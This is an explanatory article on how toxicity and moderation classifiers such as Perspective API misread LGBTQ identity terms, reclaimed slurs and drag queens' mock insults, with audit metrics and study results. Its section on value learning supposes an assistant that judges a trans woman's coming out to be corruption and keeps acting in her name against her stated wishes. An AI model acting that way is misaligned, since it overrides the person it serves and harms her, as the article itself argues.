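# How toxicity and moderation classifiers misread LGBTQ self-description and reclaimed words, and what this implies for AI that judges whether a person's values have been corrupted

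## Toxicity scores, reclaimed words and judgements of corruption

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text by how rude or offensive readers are likely to find it. News sites and social platforms use the scores to decide which comments to hold back, and AI developers use them to filter the text they train language models on and to grade what those models write. Classifiers often score harmless posts by lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer (LGBTQ) people as toxic, sometimes because the writer only names an identity and sometimes because the writer uses an old insult as a proud or friendly name.

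More speculatively, the same pattern could affect AI systems that learn a person's values and serve that person for years. Such a system may need a way to detect when someone has manipulated the person, and it could mistake coming out for a sign of manipulation.

### How a toxicity classifier works

The best-documented example is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. A publisher's software sends it a comment over the internet and gets back a score. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

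Engineers build a classifier of this kind from comments that people have rated. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists one dataset of about 160,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, which 5,000 crowd-workers rated for toxicity. Another holds some 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017, with labels for toxicity and for any mention of an identity. Engineers then fit a model to the ratings by adjusting its internal weights until its output for each comment is close to the raters' verdict. The model learns any pattern of words that correlates with the raters' objections, whatever the objections were about, so a word like "gay" can raise a score by itself.

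Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive others out of the conversation. The toxicity score, from 0 to 1, represents how likely readers are to see a comment as toxic. Perspective also returns separate scores for attributes such as threat, insult and identity attack. Customers pick a threshold and decide what to do with comments that score above it. A site might send everything above 0.7 to a human moderator, or delete it. Researchers have often used 0.7 as well, frequently without reporting the threshold.

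Hartmann and colleagues describe several gaps between the public definition of toxicity and the score. The definition requires both rudeness and driving people away, but the rating instructions accept either. The score is also uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalised it against a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean that 70 in 100 readers would object. Finally, the model receives only the text, without information about the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation. This last gap matters most for reclaimed words, because the same sentence gets the same score whoever wrote it. Adding context does not easily fix this. In one study on Jigsaw's list, raters who could see the surrounding conversation changed a significant share of their verdicts, but classifiers given the same context performed no better.

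Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It will not directly help customers move to another tool, and it says it is ending the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rescore a text to check an old finding. To reduce this loss, Hartmann and colleagues have released scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Comparisons over time were already unreliable because Jigsaw retrained the model without marking versions. When other researchers rescored one widely used set of prompts, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

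The evidence from Perspective still matters for its successors, but it calls for some caution. "Moderation classifier" covers any model that labels text as acceptable or harmful, including the newer guard models, which are language models that developers have fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Guard models can differ considerably from Perspective in design. Perspective's failures are also unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own tests for bias, so the amount of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse than closed competitors.

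### Counting the errors

Studies of these tools often use three measures, which can be defined with an invented example. Suppose that a site runs 100 posts through a classifier with a threshold of 0.7, and that careful human readers have already decided which posts are harmful. In ten of the harmless posts, the writer uses a slur in a reclaimed way.

| Posts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
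| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless, with a reclaimed slur | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless, all others | 2 | 68 | 70 |
| All posts | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags, which here is 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are harmful, which is 16 of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the classifier flags, which is 16 of 20, or 80%.

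The false positive rate is 60% (6 of 10) for harmless posts with a reclaimed slur, against about 3% for other harmless posts. An overall rate can look acceptable while one group of writers loses most of its posts, so a useful audit has to break the errors down by group.

Changing the threshold helps only partly, because a higher one flags fewer harmless posts but misses more harmful ones. If the classifier scores a friendly use of a slur higher than a real insult, no threshold will allow the friendly use and block the insult.

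Precision also depends on how common harmful posts are. If 20 of 1,000 posts are harmful, the same classifier, still with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, flags 16 harmful posts and 98 harmless ones, so its precision drops to 14%. This arithmetic applies to any detector of something rare.

### Slurs and reclamation

A slur derogates people for belonging to a group. An identity term, such as "gay" or "transgender" today, names a group without insult. In *Reclamation*, Popa-Wyatt (2020) describes reclamation as a process in which the targets take back control of words that others used to attack them. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the group use without contempt, to express pride or closeness.

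Jeshion (2020), in *Pride and Prejudiced*, distinguishes pride reclamation of slurs from insular reclamation, and Jusińska (2021), in *Slur Reclamation*, quotes her definitions in full. In pride reclamation, speakers use the word to show pride in belonging to the group and publicly present it as a fitting name for the group. The standard example is "queer". In insular reclamation, members use the word mainly to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and they do not offer it to outsiders. The standard example is the n-word among Black Americans. Pride reclamation tacitly permits outsiders to adopt the word later, while insular reclamation generally forbids them to.

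The history of "queer" shows that reclaiming a word can be slow and uneven. Popa-Wyatt notes that some homosexual men in the United States already called themselves queer in the early twentieth century, though it is unclear whether people in the gay community always used such words without contempt. By the 1980s it was a common and wounding slur. Activists then deliberately adopted it. A flyer at New York's 1990 Pride urged people to call themselves queer, and the group Queer Nation used the word in its chant. It has since become a broad label for people who are not heterosexual or whose gender differs from the one assigned at birth, and it appears in the titles of television programmes. Its use as a slur has continued, and some LGBTQ people still reject the word for that reason.

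Philosophers disagree about how reclaiming a word changes its meaning. In Jeshion's account, the word gains a second, friendly meaning and often keeps the old one for a long time. Bianchi argues that no second meaning is needed, because the speaker echoes the bigot's word while making plain, often through irony, that they reject its contempt. Jusińska considers the two accounts compatible, with repeated echoing gradually producing a new meaning. If the word has two meanings, a classifier may be able to tell them apart from the surrounding text, as with "bank". But if the friendly use depends on an attitude that listeners infer from who is speaking, a classifier that sees only the text lacks the main evidence. Bianchi's account also explains why the speaker's membership in the targeted group matters so much, since a member's rejection of the contempt is usually obvious and an outsider's is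 not.

Researchers disagree about whether outsiders can ever reclaim a slur. Popa-Wyatt holds that outsiders lack the standing to start the process on the group's behalf, and that friendly attempts often backfire because an outsider so easily evokes the oppressor. In *Who Reclaims Slurs?*, Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022) respond with data in which outsiders do succeed under some special circumstances, and conclude that restricting reclamation to group members is only an approximation. The exception seems narrow, but it means that a moderation rule that allows the word only when the writer belongs to the group would get some cases wrong, even if it could identify members reliably.

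Members also disagree among themselves. Some, the "reclaimers", regard a slur as part of their history and want to change its value, while "absolutists" think it will always hurt and should be dropped. *The harms of non-derogatory uses of slurs and the Potential Normalization Argument* (Zeman, 2025) discusses a more general worry, from Moreno Zurita and Pérez-Navarro, that every use of a slur does some moral harm because it makes later, hostile uses more likely. Moreno Zurita and Pérez-Navarro distinguish settings where speakers know their audience well from settings where they cannot predict how listeners will take the word. A public post is plainly the second kind, so a moderator has some reason to hesitate over a reclaimed slur there. But they do not call for a general ban, and they leave speakers to weigh the harms against the benefits. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and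 colleagues, 2026), which applies Jeshion's distinction to moderation, found low agreement among community members about which posts with slurs to report as hate speech. The "careful human readers" in the invented table are therefore a simplification, and in real audits somebody has to choose whose verdict counts as correct.

Kellogg Insight's *To reclaim a slur or reject it* reports research by Wang, Cheng and Whitson that compared people who call themselves by a slur with people who deny that it fits them. Using the slur for oneself weakened it more than denying it did, but observers judged people who used it this way less likable and less fit to be hired or promoted. A system that learned from such observers could learn their bias against the speaker as well as their opinion of the word.

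### When a person's self-description changes

Value learning means inferring what a person values from what they say, choose and approve, so that an AI system can act on it. The person the system serves is its principal. People's values change over a lifetime, and a system that never updated would end up acting on values its principal no longer held. But a system that accepted every update would be easy to exploit, since a fraudster or a controlling partner could change what the principal asks for and let the system carry it out. Designers may therefore want the system to be able to make a corruption judgement, which is a conclusion that the principal's present values result from manipulation or damage and that the system should not follow them as they stand. A legitimate value change, by contrast, is one that should count as the person's own, on whatever philosophical account of "own" is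 correct.

A hypothetical user, Nora, has had an assistant handle her letters and plans for eleven years, during which she went by a man's name and described herself as a man. She then tells the assistant that she is a trans woman, and soon afterwards starts to call herself a dyke, a slur for lesbians that activists set out to reclaim after "queer". She sees less of her old friends and wants different things from the coming years. Some of these changes also occur in people drawn into a cult, and many strangers would rate the new word as abusive. If the assistant concludes that something has corrupted her and goes on serving the man in its records, it has made a false positive. This is more harmful than hiding a comment, because the assistant now acts in her name against her stated wishes. An assistant that never made such judgements would avoid this error, but its recall would be zero, and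 it would also obey instructions that a swindler had talked another user into giving. Unlike Perspective, the assistant has years of information about the speaker. It is uncertain whether this would protect Nora, since the same history makes her new self-description look like a break with her past. No published experiment appears to have tested this on a real system, so any answer has to be inferred from how moderation classifiers have treated people like her.

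## Why the word "gay" raised toxicity scores

In 2017 Wired ranked American states and towns by the toxicity of their online commenters, using Perspective scores for 92 million comments on forums that ran Disqus. Vermont ranked worst among the states. Jessamyn West, a librarian there, tested descriptions of people in Perspective and found that calling oneself black or gay raised the score. *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (Engadget, 2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87 percent, while "I am a man" was rated among the least toxic phrases.

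Engadget's reporter then tried other sentences. "I am a black trans woman with HIV" scored 77 percent and "I am a black sex worker" scored 89 percent. "People will die if they kill Obamacare" scored 95 percent without naming any group, so identity terms were not the model's only problem. Plain self-descriptions could therefore score well above 70 percent, but a few sentences typed by people looking for failures cannot show how often Perspective misjudged real comments.

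Jigsaw told Engadget that Perspective was still a work in progress and that it expected false positives. *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) reports Jigsaw's formal statement, which described an early-stage technology that would "naturally improve over time". A more useful explanation came from an anonymous person familiar with Jigsaw, who told Roberts that online comments containing such phrases often also contained swear words or other offensive language. Jigsaw's engineers soon published a fuller version of this explanation. To improve the tool, they had to work out what was missing from the training data and add it.

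### How a word became evidence of toxicity

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the raised toxicity scores for "gay" to the models' training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all training comments.

The 3% is the probability that a toxic comment contains the word. A classifier needs the reverse, the probability that a comment containing the word is toxic. Bayes' rule converts one into the other (the vertical bar means "given"):

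P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

An estimated 10% of all comments in the training set were toxic, compared with 58% of those containing "gay" (about 370 of 640). Dixon and colleagues do not report the 58%. It is calculated from their rounded frequencies and assumes that toxic comments were as common in the training set as in the test set. The same calculation gives very different results for other words.

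| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The figures for rare words are shaky. "Transgender", for instance, appeared in only about five toxic comments.

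The 58% describes that collection of comments fairly, but it is a bad estimate for "I am a gay man", which is harmless. In principle, a model could use the surrounding words to tell harmless uses of "gay" from toxic ones. Dixon and colleagues used convolutional neural networks, which process short runs of neighbouring words and can learn such distinctions. But a model learns them from its errors on training examples, and the training set held only about 270 harmless comments with "gay" in them, so treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity added little to the model's total error. Short self-descriptions were especially likely to score too high, because they contain few other words that could affect the score and because toxic comments tended to be short too.

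Vasserman's talk slides, in *Conversation—AI*, give example toxicity scores from a model trained without any correction. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82. A sentence saying that being transgender is independent of sexual orientation scored 0.52, and a definition of the word "Muslim" scored 0.46.

According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a teaching page for developers, Jigsaw tested the model and audited the raters' labels for accuracy before users complained. The model did well on the test data. After the complaints, a second audit found that the labels on comments with identity terms were correct. The training data had too few harmless comments containing those terms.

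Ordinary test data could hardly have revealed this, because it came from the same source and had the same shortage of harmless comments containing "gay". At the frequencies above, only about 70 of the nearly 29,000 harmless test comments contained the word. Flagging all of them would have raised a model's overall false positive rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

Google also says on its page that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. The frequencies Dixon and colleagues published do not support such a broad claim. Of the 13 words they list, only "gay" appeared more often in toxic comments than in non-toxic ones.

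### Adding the missing comments

To find errors tied to particular words, Dixon and colleagues wrote harmless sentence templates, such as "I am [identity]", and toxic ones, such as "I hate all [identity]", and filled them with about 50 identity terms. Half of the resulting 77,000 sentences were toxic. Since every term went through the same templates, a difference in errors between two terms had to come from the terms themselves.

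They then chose a threshold for each model and calculated the false positive rate (FPR) on the template sentences, first overall and then for each term t. Their summary measure adds up the distances between the two:

False positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

A sum of zero would mean that harmless sentences were equally likely to be misjudged as toxic whichever term they contained. The error rate could still be high, as long as it was the same for every term.

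To correct this, the team added harmless texts containing the over-represented terms until the toxic share for each term matched that of the whole collection, treating texts of different lengths separately. They took the 4,620 new texts from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. By the arithmetic above, "gay" alone would have needed roughly 3,200 new texts, because 370 toxic comments are 9.6% of about 3,850.

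The experiment compared three kinds of model, each trained ten times: one on the original comments, one with the 4,620 chosen texts added, and a control with 4,620 random Wikipedia texts added. The chosen texts reduced the false positive equality difference by 29%, while the random texts increased it by about 5%, so the gain came from the choice of texts, not the extra volume. The chosen texts also reduced the corresponding difference for missed toxic sentences by 16%, and performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. However, false positive rates still varied between terms. The team also tested the repair on the same list of terms that guided it, so the experiment gives little information about words not on that list.

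Dixon and colleagues distinguish this bias in the model from unfairness in its use. If a site deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, people who write "gay" lose their comments. If moderators check every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, those people's comments may appear sooner than others. If AI developers use the scores to choose training text for a language model, they can pass the bias on to that model.

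### Why Jigsaw changed its measure

Error rates depend on the threshold, the score above which a customer treats text as toxic. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by using AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means every toxic text scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

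AUC can hide the bias if it is calculated only on comments that contain the same identity term. Suppose a model adds 0.4 to the score of every comment that contains "gay". The toxic comments among these still score above the harmless ones, so the AUC stays high, even though the harmless ones may now score higher than insults aimed at other people. Dixon and colleagues therefore introduced pinned AUC, which they calculated on a mix of comments, half containing the term and half drawn from the whole collection.

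Pinned AUC worked on the template sentences, where every term had equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples, but it fails on uneven data. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with Perspective's first version. Randomly removing half of the harmless sentences with "gay" from the test set raised the pinned AUC for "gay" from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the model had improved, although it had not changed. Pinned AUC averages over several kinds of comparison, weighting each by its number of pairs. The bias appears in comparisons between a harmless comment containing the term and a toxic comment from elsewhere, and these count for less when there are fewer harmless comments with the term. Real comment sections have the same shortage, so the measure could understate the bias where it was most likely to occur.

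*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) replaced pinned AUC with measures that keep the comparisons separate. In these measures, the "subgroup" is the comments that mention a given identity, the "background" is all other comments, and "positive" means toxic.

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments within the subgroup. A low value means that the model cannot tell them apart.
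- Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup comments. A low value means that harmless comments about the group outscore real abuse elsewhere, which leads to false positives.
- Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC compares harmless background comments with toxic subgroup comments. A low value means that the model tends to miss abuse of the group.

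Removing half of the harmless "gay" sentences at random would leave all three measures roughly unchanged. Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare Perspective's first version with its sixth, which Jigsaw had built with the repair. On the template sentences, the BPSN values for LGBTQ terms changed most.

| Term | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
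| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about someone else more than half the time. The subgroup AUC for each of these terms was at least 0.98, meaning that among sentences with the same term, toxic ones outscored harmless ones in at least 98% of comparisons. The model already separated "I am gay" from "I hate all gay people", but it scored both too high. By the sixth version, harmless sentences with "gay" outscored toxic sentences about someone else in 16% of comparisons, down from 43%.

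Another measure, the average equality gap, detects shifts too small to put harmless comments above toxic ones. For harmless comments, it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that a comment about the group is as likely to score above a comment about anyone else as below it. After the repair, the gap for "gay" fell only from 0.48 to 0.47, so a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than a harmless background sentence about 97 times in 100, although usually by a smaller margin than before. For "queer", the gap grew from 0.28 to 0.38.

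Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on real comments from the Civil Comments collection. Raters had judged 28% of the comments that mentioned homosexuality to be toxic, against 8% of all comments. The sixth version did better for most groups on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most text. Results changed much less across comments of all lengths. Both versions showed more bias on real comments than on the templates.

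### What outside tests found after the repair

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* describes a test of 198 phrases in English, French and German. A harmless sentence ending "as a gay man" scored 30% for toxicity in English, 5% in French and 71% in German. Jigsaw's published fix had balanced English words, and a model trained on comments in another language could still learn the bias. Jigsaw defended its tool in VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, saying that it focuses on false positives at the high thresholds most customers use. By that standard the English score is harmless, but the German score would exceed a 70% threshold.

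*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence against a continuing bias towards particular groups. The team designed 29 kinds of test, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 21 staff members of organisations that work against online hate. The final set has 3,728 short English sentences, which the team labelled as hateful or not. They kept a sentence only if at least four out of five trained annotators agreed with its label.

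Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020, using its "identity attack" score, with a threshold of 0.5, instead of its toxicity score. On matching sentences about seven groups, its accuracy ranged only from 79.6% for Muslims to 80.8% for both gay people and trans people. Accuracy varied much more in a research model they trained on a widely used set of tweets, which correctly classified 35% of the sentences about women and 69% to 74% of those about the other groups.

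So by late 2020 Perspective does not seem to have treated gay or trans people worse than the other targeted groups. The comparison leaves out people who are rarely abused for their identity, such as straight people or men, so it cannot show that "gay" had become as neutral as "straight". Accuracy also counts false positives and missed abuse together, so two groups with the same accuracy could face different errors. Perspective's results look worse when they are broken down by kind of sentence.

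| Kind of sentence | Correct label | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral statement naming a group | Not hateful | 84.1% |
| Positive statement about a group | Not hateful | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 28.4% |
| Objection that refers to a hateful remark | Not hateful | 18.4% |
| Objection that quotes a hateful remark | Not hateful | 15.6% |
| Hateful statement with a negation, such as "No [identity] deserves to die" | Not hateful | 3.8% |
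| Hateful use of a slur | Hateful | 66.0% |

Perspective flagged about 72% of the reclaimed uses of slurs and 66% of the hateful ones. The two sets contain different mixes of slurs, so the gap means little, but there is no sign that the model could distinguish the two kinds of use. It misjudged every reclaimed use of the n-word and of two forms of a slur for gay men. The totals imply that it correctly judged 12 of 15 reclaimed uses of "queer". Activists had invited everyone to use that word, so harmless examples of it were probably easier to find in ordinary text.

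The sentences contained enough evidence to classify them correctly. Like the model, the annotators saw only the sentence and had no information about the writer, yet they nearly always agreed that it was harmless. The same applies to counter-speech (replies that object to hate).

*The Google Perspective API and minority discrimination*, an undated analysis that draws on HateCheck, found that Perspective no longer flagged most of the sentences from 2017. But Perspective scored 6,429 of 25,000 tweets with LGBTQ hashtags above 0.7, almost three times as many as for other movements. That share is not a false positive rate, since some of the tweets were hostile and others may have been offensive by any standard. Swear words and sexual terms were the most typical of the high-scoring tweets, while "gay" and "queer" were common in both high-scoring and low-scoring tweets. This suggests that the main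 trigger had moved from the names of groups to the words around them.

All these results describe versions of Perspective that Jigsaw has since replaced, and researchers had to audit newer commercial services separately in 2024 and 2025. The limits of the repair still matter for later classifiers. That repair worked for "gay" because the raters' labels were right and Wikipedia had plenty of harmless sentences with the word. An encyclopaedia contains few friendly uses of a slur, so engineers would have to collect them from people who use the word that way and find raters who recognise those uses as harmless. If the raters mark them as toxic, adding more examples strengthens the error.

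## Drag performers' tweets scored against those of white nationalists

Drag performers often use friendly insults and reclaimed slurs, which an encyclopaedia lacks. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States and by white nationalists. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of the white nationalists. InternetLab, the research centre in São Paulo that produced the study, first posted the findings in June 2019, so the scores are at least a year and a half older than the HateCheck results.

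The team also examined how the performers used language, and found that Perspective failed to recognise when conventionally offensive words meant something else in LGBTQ speech. In *Contribuição do InternetLab ao Expediente T-8.764.298*, a submission to a Colombian court hearing a case against Meta, Brito Cruz, Martins and colleagues add that the tool treated "sissy", "gay", "lesbian" and "queer" as potentially toxic whatever the context. They suspect that the training data were inconsistent or one-sided, which agrees with Jigsaw's own diagnosis for "gay" and "lesbian". But most people know "sissy" as an insult, so adding sentences from Wikipedia would probably do little to change its score.

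Some retellings go beyond what the study found. The headline of Leiden University's *Why a drag queen is given less exposure than a white supremacist* (2020) is about how many people see a post, and Leiden Science Magazine's *AI* cites the study for the claim that drag queens are the most-banned group on Twitter. Toxicity scores cannot establish either claim. They only indicate what could happen if a platform used them to hide or delete tweets.

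### Reading and mock impoliteness

Drag queens trade insults in a game they call "reading". *Haute couture?* (2023), an article on the television contest RuPaul's Drag Race, describes reading as aiming witty and often cutthroat mock insults at fellow drag queens. The show has made it a regular challenge. The article's full title includes an example, "Haute couture? More like haute glue!", apparently a pun on the hot glue that holds a cheap costume together.

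Linguists class "reading", the insults drag queens trade with each other, as mock impoliteness. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) uses the linguist Jonathan Culpeper's definition, in which an impolite form clashes so obviously with the setting that it loses its usual effect. Friends in many communities do this, but Díaz and colleagues see the practice among drag queens as distinctive because the insults include slurs that outsiders use to harass them. Performers who trade these words with friends get used to hearing them and learn to answer back.

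Much of this argument comes from McKinnon (2017), who analysed the backstage talk of four drag queens in *Building a thick skin for each other*. He argues that members of the group welcome remarks that would be rude elsewhere because they think they need a thick skin in a hostile world. Linguists have studied insults among gay people since the 1970s, but Passa (2023), in *Reading Is What*, describes research on impoliteness in drag as relatively scarce and McKinnon as one of the few to have done it. The talk of four performers can show what the insults do in a conversation, but showing that the practice makes people more resilient would require comparing them over time with people who do not do it.

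The friendliness is easier to establish than the resilience, and it is enough to show where a toxicity score goes wrong. In one tweet from the InternetLab study, the drag queen Darienne Lake congratulates someone on a television appearance: "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol." Apart from one conventionally rude word, the tweet is all praise.

Lake's tweet would be unlikely to drive the person it congratulates away from the conversation. But Perspective's raters could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, and some of them might consider "bitch" rude enough. The joke about glue is an insult with no rude words. A model that relies heavily on vocabulary would probably score the compliment as more toxic than the insult.

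### How much the comparison proves

Perspective's toxicity score is meant to estimate rudeness, so a white nationalist who argues for racial separation in courteous sentences can get a low score. The tool is working as designed in that case, but a site that relied on the score to find hate speech would miss a good deal of it.

This defence covers only the white nationalists' half of the comparison. If Perspective gives a friendly tweet a high score, that is a mistake by the tool's own standard, whether or not anyone also scores white nationalists' tweets. Dias Oliva and colleagues also judge the tool by its effects. They worry that automated moderation that doesn't account for the social function of mock impoliteness may reinforce harmful biases, contrary to its purpose. On that view, it matters a great deal whose posts a platform would remove first if it acted on the scores.

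Ranking accounts by average toxicity is a poor guide to whom a filter would silence, because moderators usually act on one tweet at a time. Suppose one account has nine tweets that score 0.2 and one that scores 0.95, while another has ten tweets that all score 0.4. The second account has the higher average, 0.40 against 0.275, but a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would remove one tweet from the first account and none from the second. The team's examination of individual tweets partly makes up for this by showing particular errors, but it does not give a false positive rate for drag queens.

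Swearing probably explains part of the gap as well. Drag queens swear for comic effect, and swear words were typical of the high-scoring tweets with LGBTQ hashtags described earlier. Dias Oliva and colleagues argue, and Díaz and colleagues repeat, that the performers use many of these swear words and slurs playfully, so Perspective misreads the swearing too. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the high scores were correct, but it leaves open how much of the problem is particular to LGBTQ speech. It would be useful to compare the drag queens with straight comedians who swear just as much. If the comedians scored as high, the problem would be how Perspective treats playful swearing by anyone, and it would affect drag queens mainly because they swear more than most people.

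### Ordinary users, grouped by pronoun

Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary Twitter users and counted their swear words in *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions*. They started with about 2 million people who had tweeted about Covid-19 and listed pronouns in their profiles. They sorted them into eight groups by pronoun and sampled between 377 and 560 users from each. They collected up to 1,000 recent tweets per user, about 3.9 million in all. The study counts people as non-binary if they list anything beyond "she" or "he", such as "they" or the newer pronoun "xe". Trans men and women who list only "he" or "she" are therefore in the binary groups.

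The team scored the tweets with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. Its developers trained it on comments that Jigsaw released for a competition on reducing unintended bias, so it was designed with the problem of identity terms in mind. The groups below are ordered from the most common pronouns to the rarest.

| Pronouns in profile | Tweets with profanity | Tweets scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
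| she | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| he | 17.1% | 2.8% |
| she/they | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| they | 15.4% | 4.1% |
| he/they | 15.4% | 4.2% |
| she/he/they | 14.6% | 4.7% |
| they/xe | 13.9% | 5.1% |
| he/they/xe | 14.2% | 5.9% |

The rarer a group's pronouns, the more often Detoxify scored its tweets above 0.9. The highest rate is about two and a half times the lowest. The paper's text gives the share as less than 1% for every group, which contradicts its table. The table looks more trustworthy because its counts and percentages agree. Even dividing the counts by all the tweets collected gives between 1.9% and 4.5%. In a later version with the same title, Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues kept the statement about 1% but left out the table.

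On either figure, a large majority of tweets in every group scored low. The median score was 0.0032 for "he/they/xe" and 0.0009 for "he", a difference no filter would act on. The correlation between a group's size and its toxicity scores was 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. That is normally considered weak, though the later version calls it strong. The difference that matters for moderation is among the few tweets with very high scores.

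Profanity cannot explain that difference, since the non-binary groups swore less. Profanity and toxicity scores do appear linked in the counts, although Dorn and colleagues conclude that their figures suggest no link. In five of the six non-binary groups, about three in five of the highly toxic tweets contained profanity, compared with only about one in seven of all their tweets. A calculation from the counts for "he/they/xe" shows that Detoxify scored 25% of the tweets with profanity above 0.9, compared with about 3% of the rest. For "she/they" the figures were 16% and about 2%. Swearing made a high score much more likely in both groups, but it raised the odds more for the users with the rarer pronouns. Something else in their tweets, or in what they were swearing about, added to the scores.

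Dorn and colleagues hypothesize that the classifier mistakes the dialect of queer communities for toxicity, but they had no human judgments of the tweets to test this against. Some of the high scores were obviously wrong. A non-binary user's complaint that "these fucking ladybug cockroach monsters will be the death of me" scored 0.998. But a user with binary pronouns got the same score for a tweet that reported and quoted a death threat, so the mistakes they list were not confined to one group.

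A different explanation is that non-binary users actually wrote more hostile tweets, perhaps because they were replying to more hostility. The groups with the rarest pronouns also received replies with the highest median scores. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, and both may be partly true. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports that the finding led Dorn to a follow-up study, which produced QueerReclaimLex, a set of sentences containing reclaimed slurs, judged by people the slurs target.

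### Offence as a relation between people

Human verdicts help only if the people giving them know what to look for, and Díaz and colleagues, who worked at Google Research and DeepMind, question whether the words alone are enough to judge by. They argue that offensiveness is a relation between people, so an observer needs to know who produced a remark, who received it, whom it targeted and who else saw it. In her tweet, Darienne Lake congratulates the person she calls a bitch. If a stranger sent that person the same word during an argument, the person would still be both target and receiver, but would have a different relation to the writer.

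Twitter makes these relations hard to see. A drag queen may write for other drag queens, who share her sense of what counts as a joke, but anybody can read the tweet. Researchers call this mixing of audiences that would be separate in daily life "context collapse". A stranger who takes her joking insult as sincere has made a reasonable guess from what they can see, and so has a rater who sees the tweet in a spreadsheet.

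Díaz and colleagues argue that an observer judging an exchange of slurs must ask whether both parties consent, and also what the language does to them and to others who belong to the group it describes. Both drag queens have to recognise the exchange as a game, and should consent to it, because a newcomer to drag may take it for malice. But two homophobes can also consent to trading anti-gay slurs, and may feel closer for it. Díaz and colleagues do not want platforms to protect that conversation. Slurs between drag queens build solidarity among the people the words were meant to hurt, while homophobes who trade them build solidarity at those people's expense.

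The paper compares drag queens with the Cynics to show that insult has served such purposes before. The Cynics were ancient Greek philosophers who used offensive speech against social convention and trained themselves for hardship. Diogenes, the best known of them, rolled in hot sand in summer and embraced snow-covered statues in winter. The comparison makes it easier to understand how people might develop a thick skin through practice, but it is not evidence about what happens when drag queens tweet.

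Díaz and colleagues explain persuasively why a score based on words alone goes wrong, but their account is much less useful as a rule for moderators. They propose the "verifiable absence of harm" as a sufficient condition for allowing offensive language. Hardly any public tweet could meet it, since nobody can verify that no reader was hurt. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how a platform should weigh an offended passer-by against two friends enjoying themselves. Moderators who follow the account will have to decide whose interests count for more, and they cannot leave that decision to a classifier.

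Readers also differ in how they react to abuse. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ respondents were more likely than others to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic. Drag queens' banter therefore doesn't show that LGBTQ people want weaker filters, because a random comment on 4chan, unlike banter between friends, usually comes from a stranger. Díaz and colleagues add that people who often face insults may stay in a discussion longer than others would, so Jigsaw's test of whether readers leave could underestimate the harm done to them.

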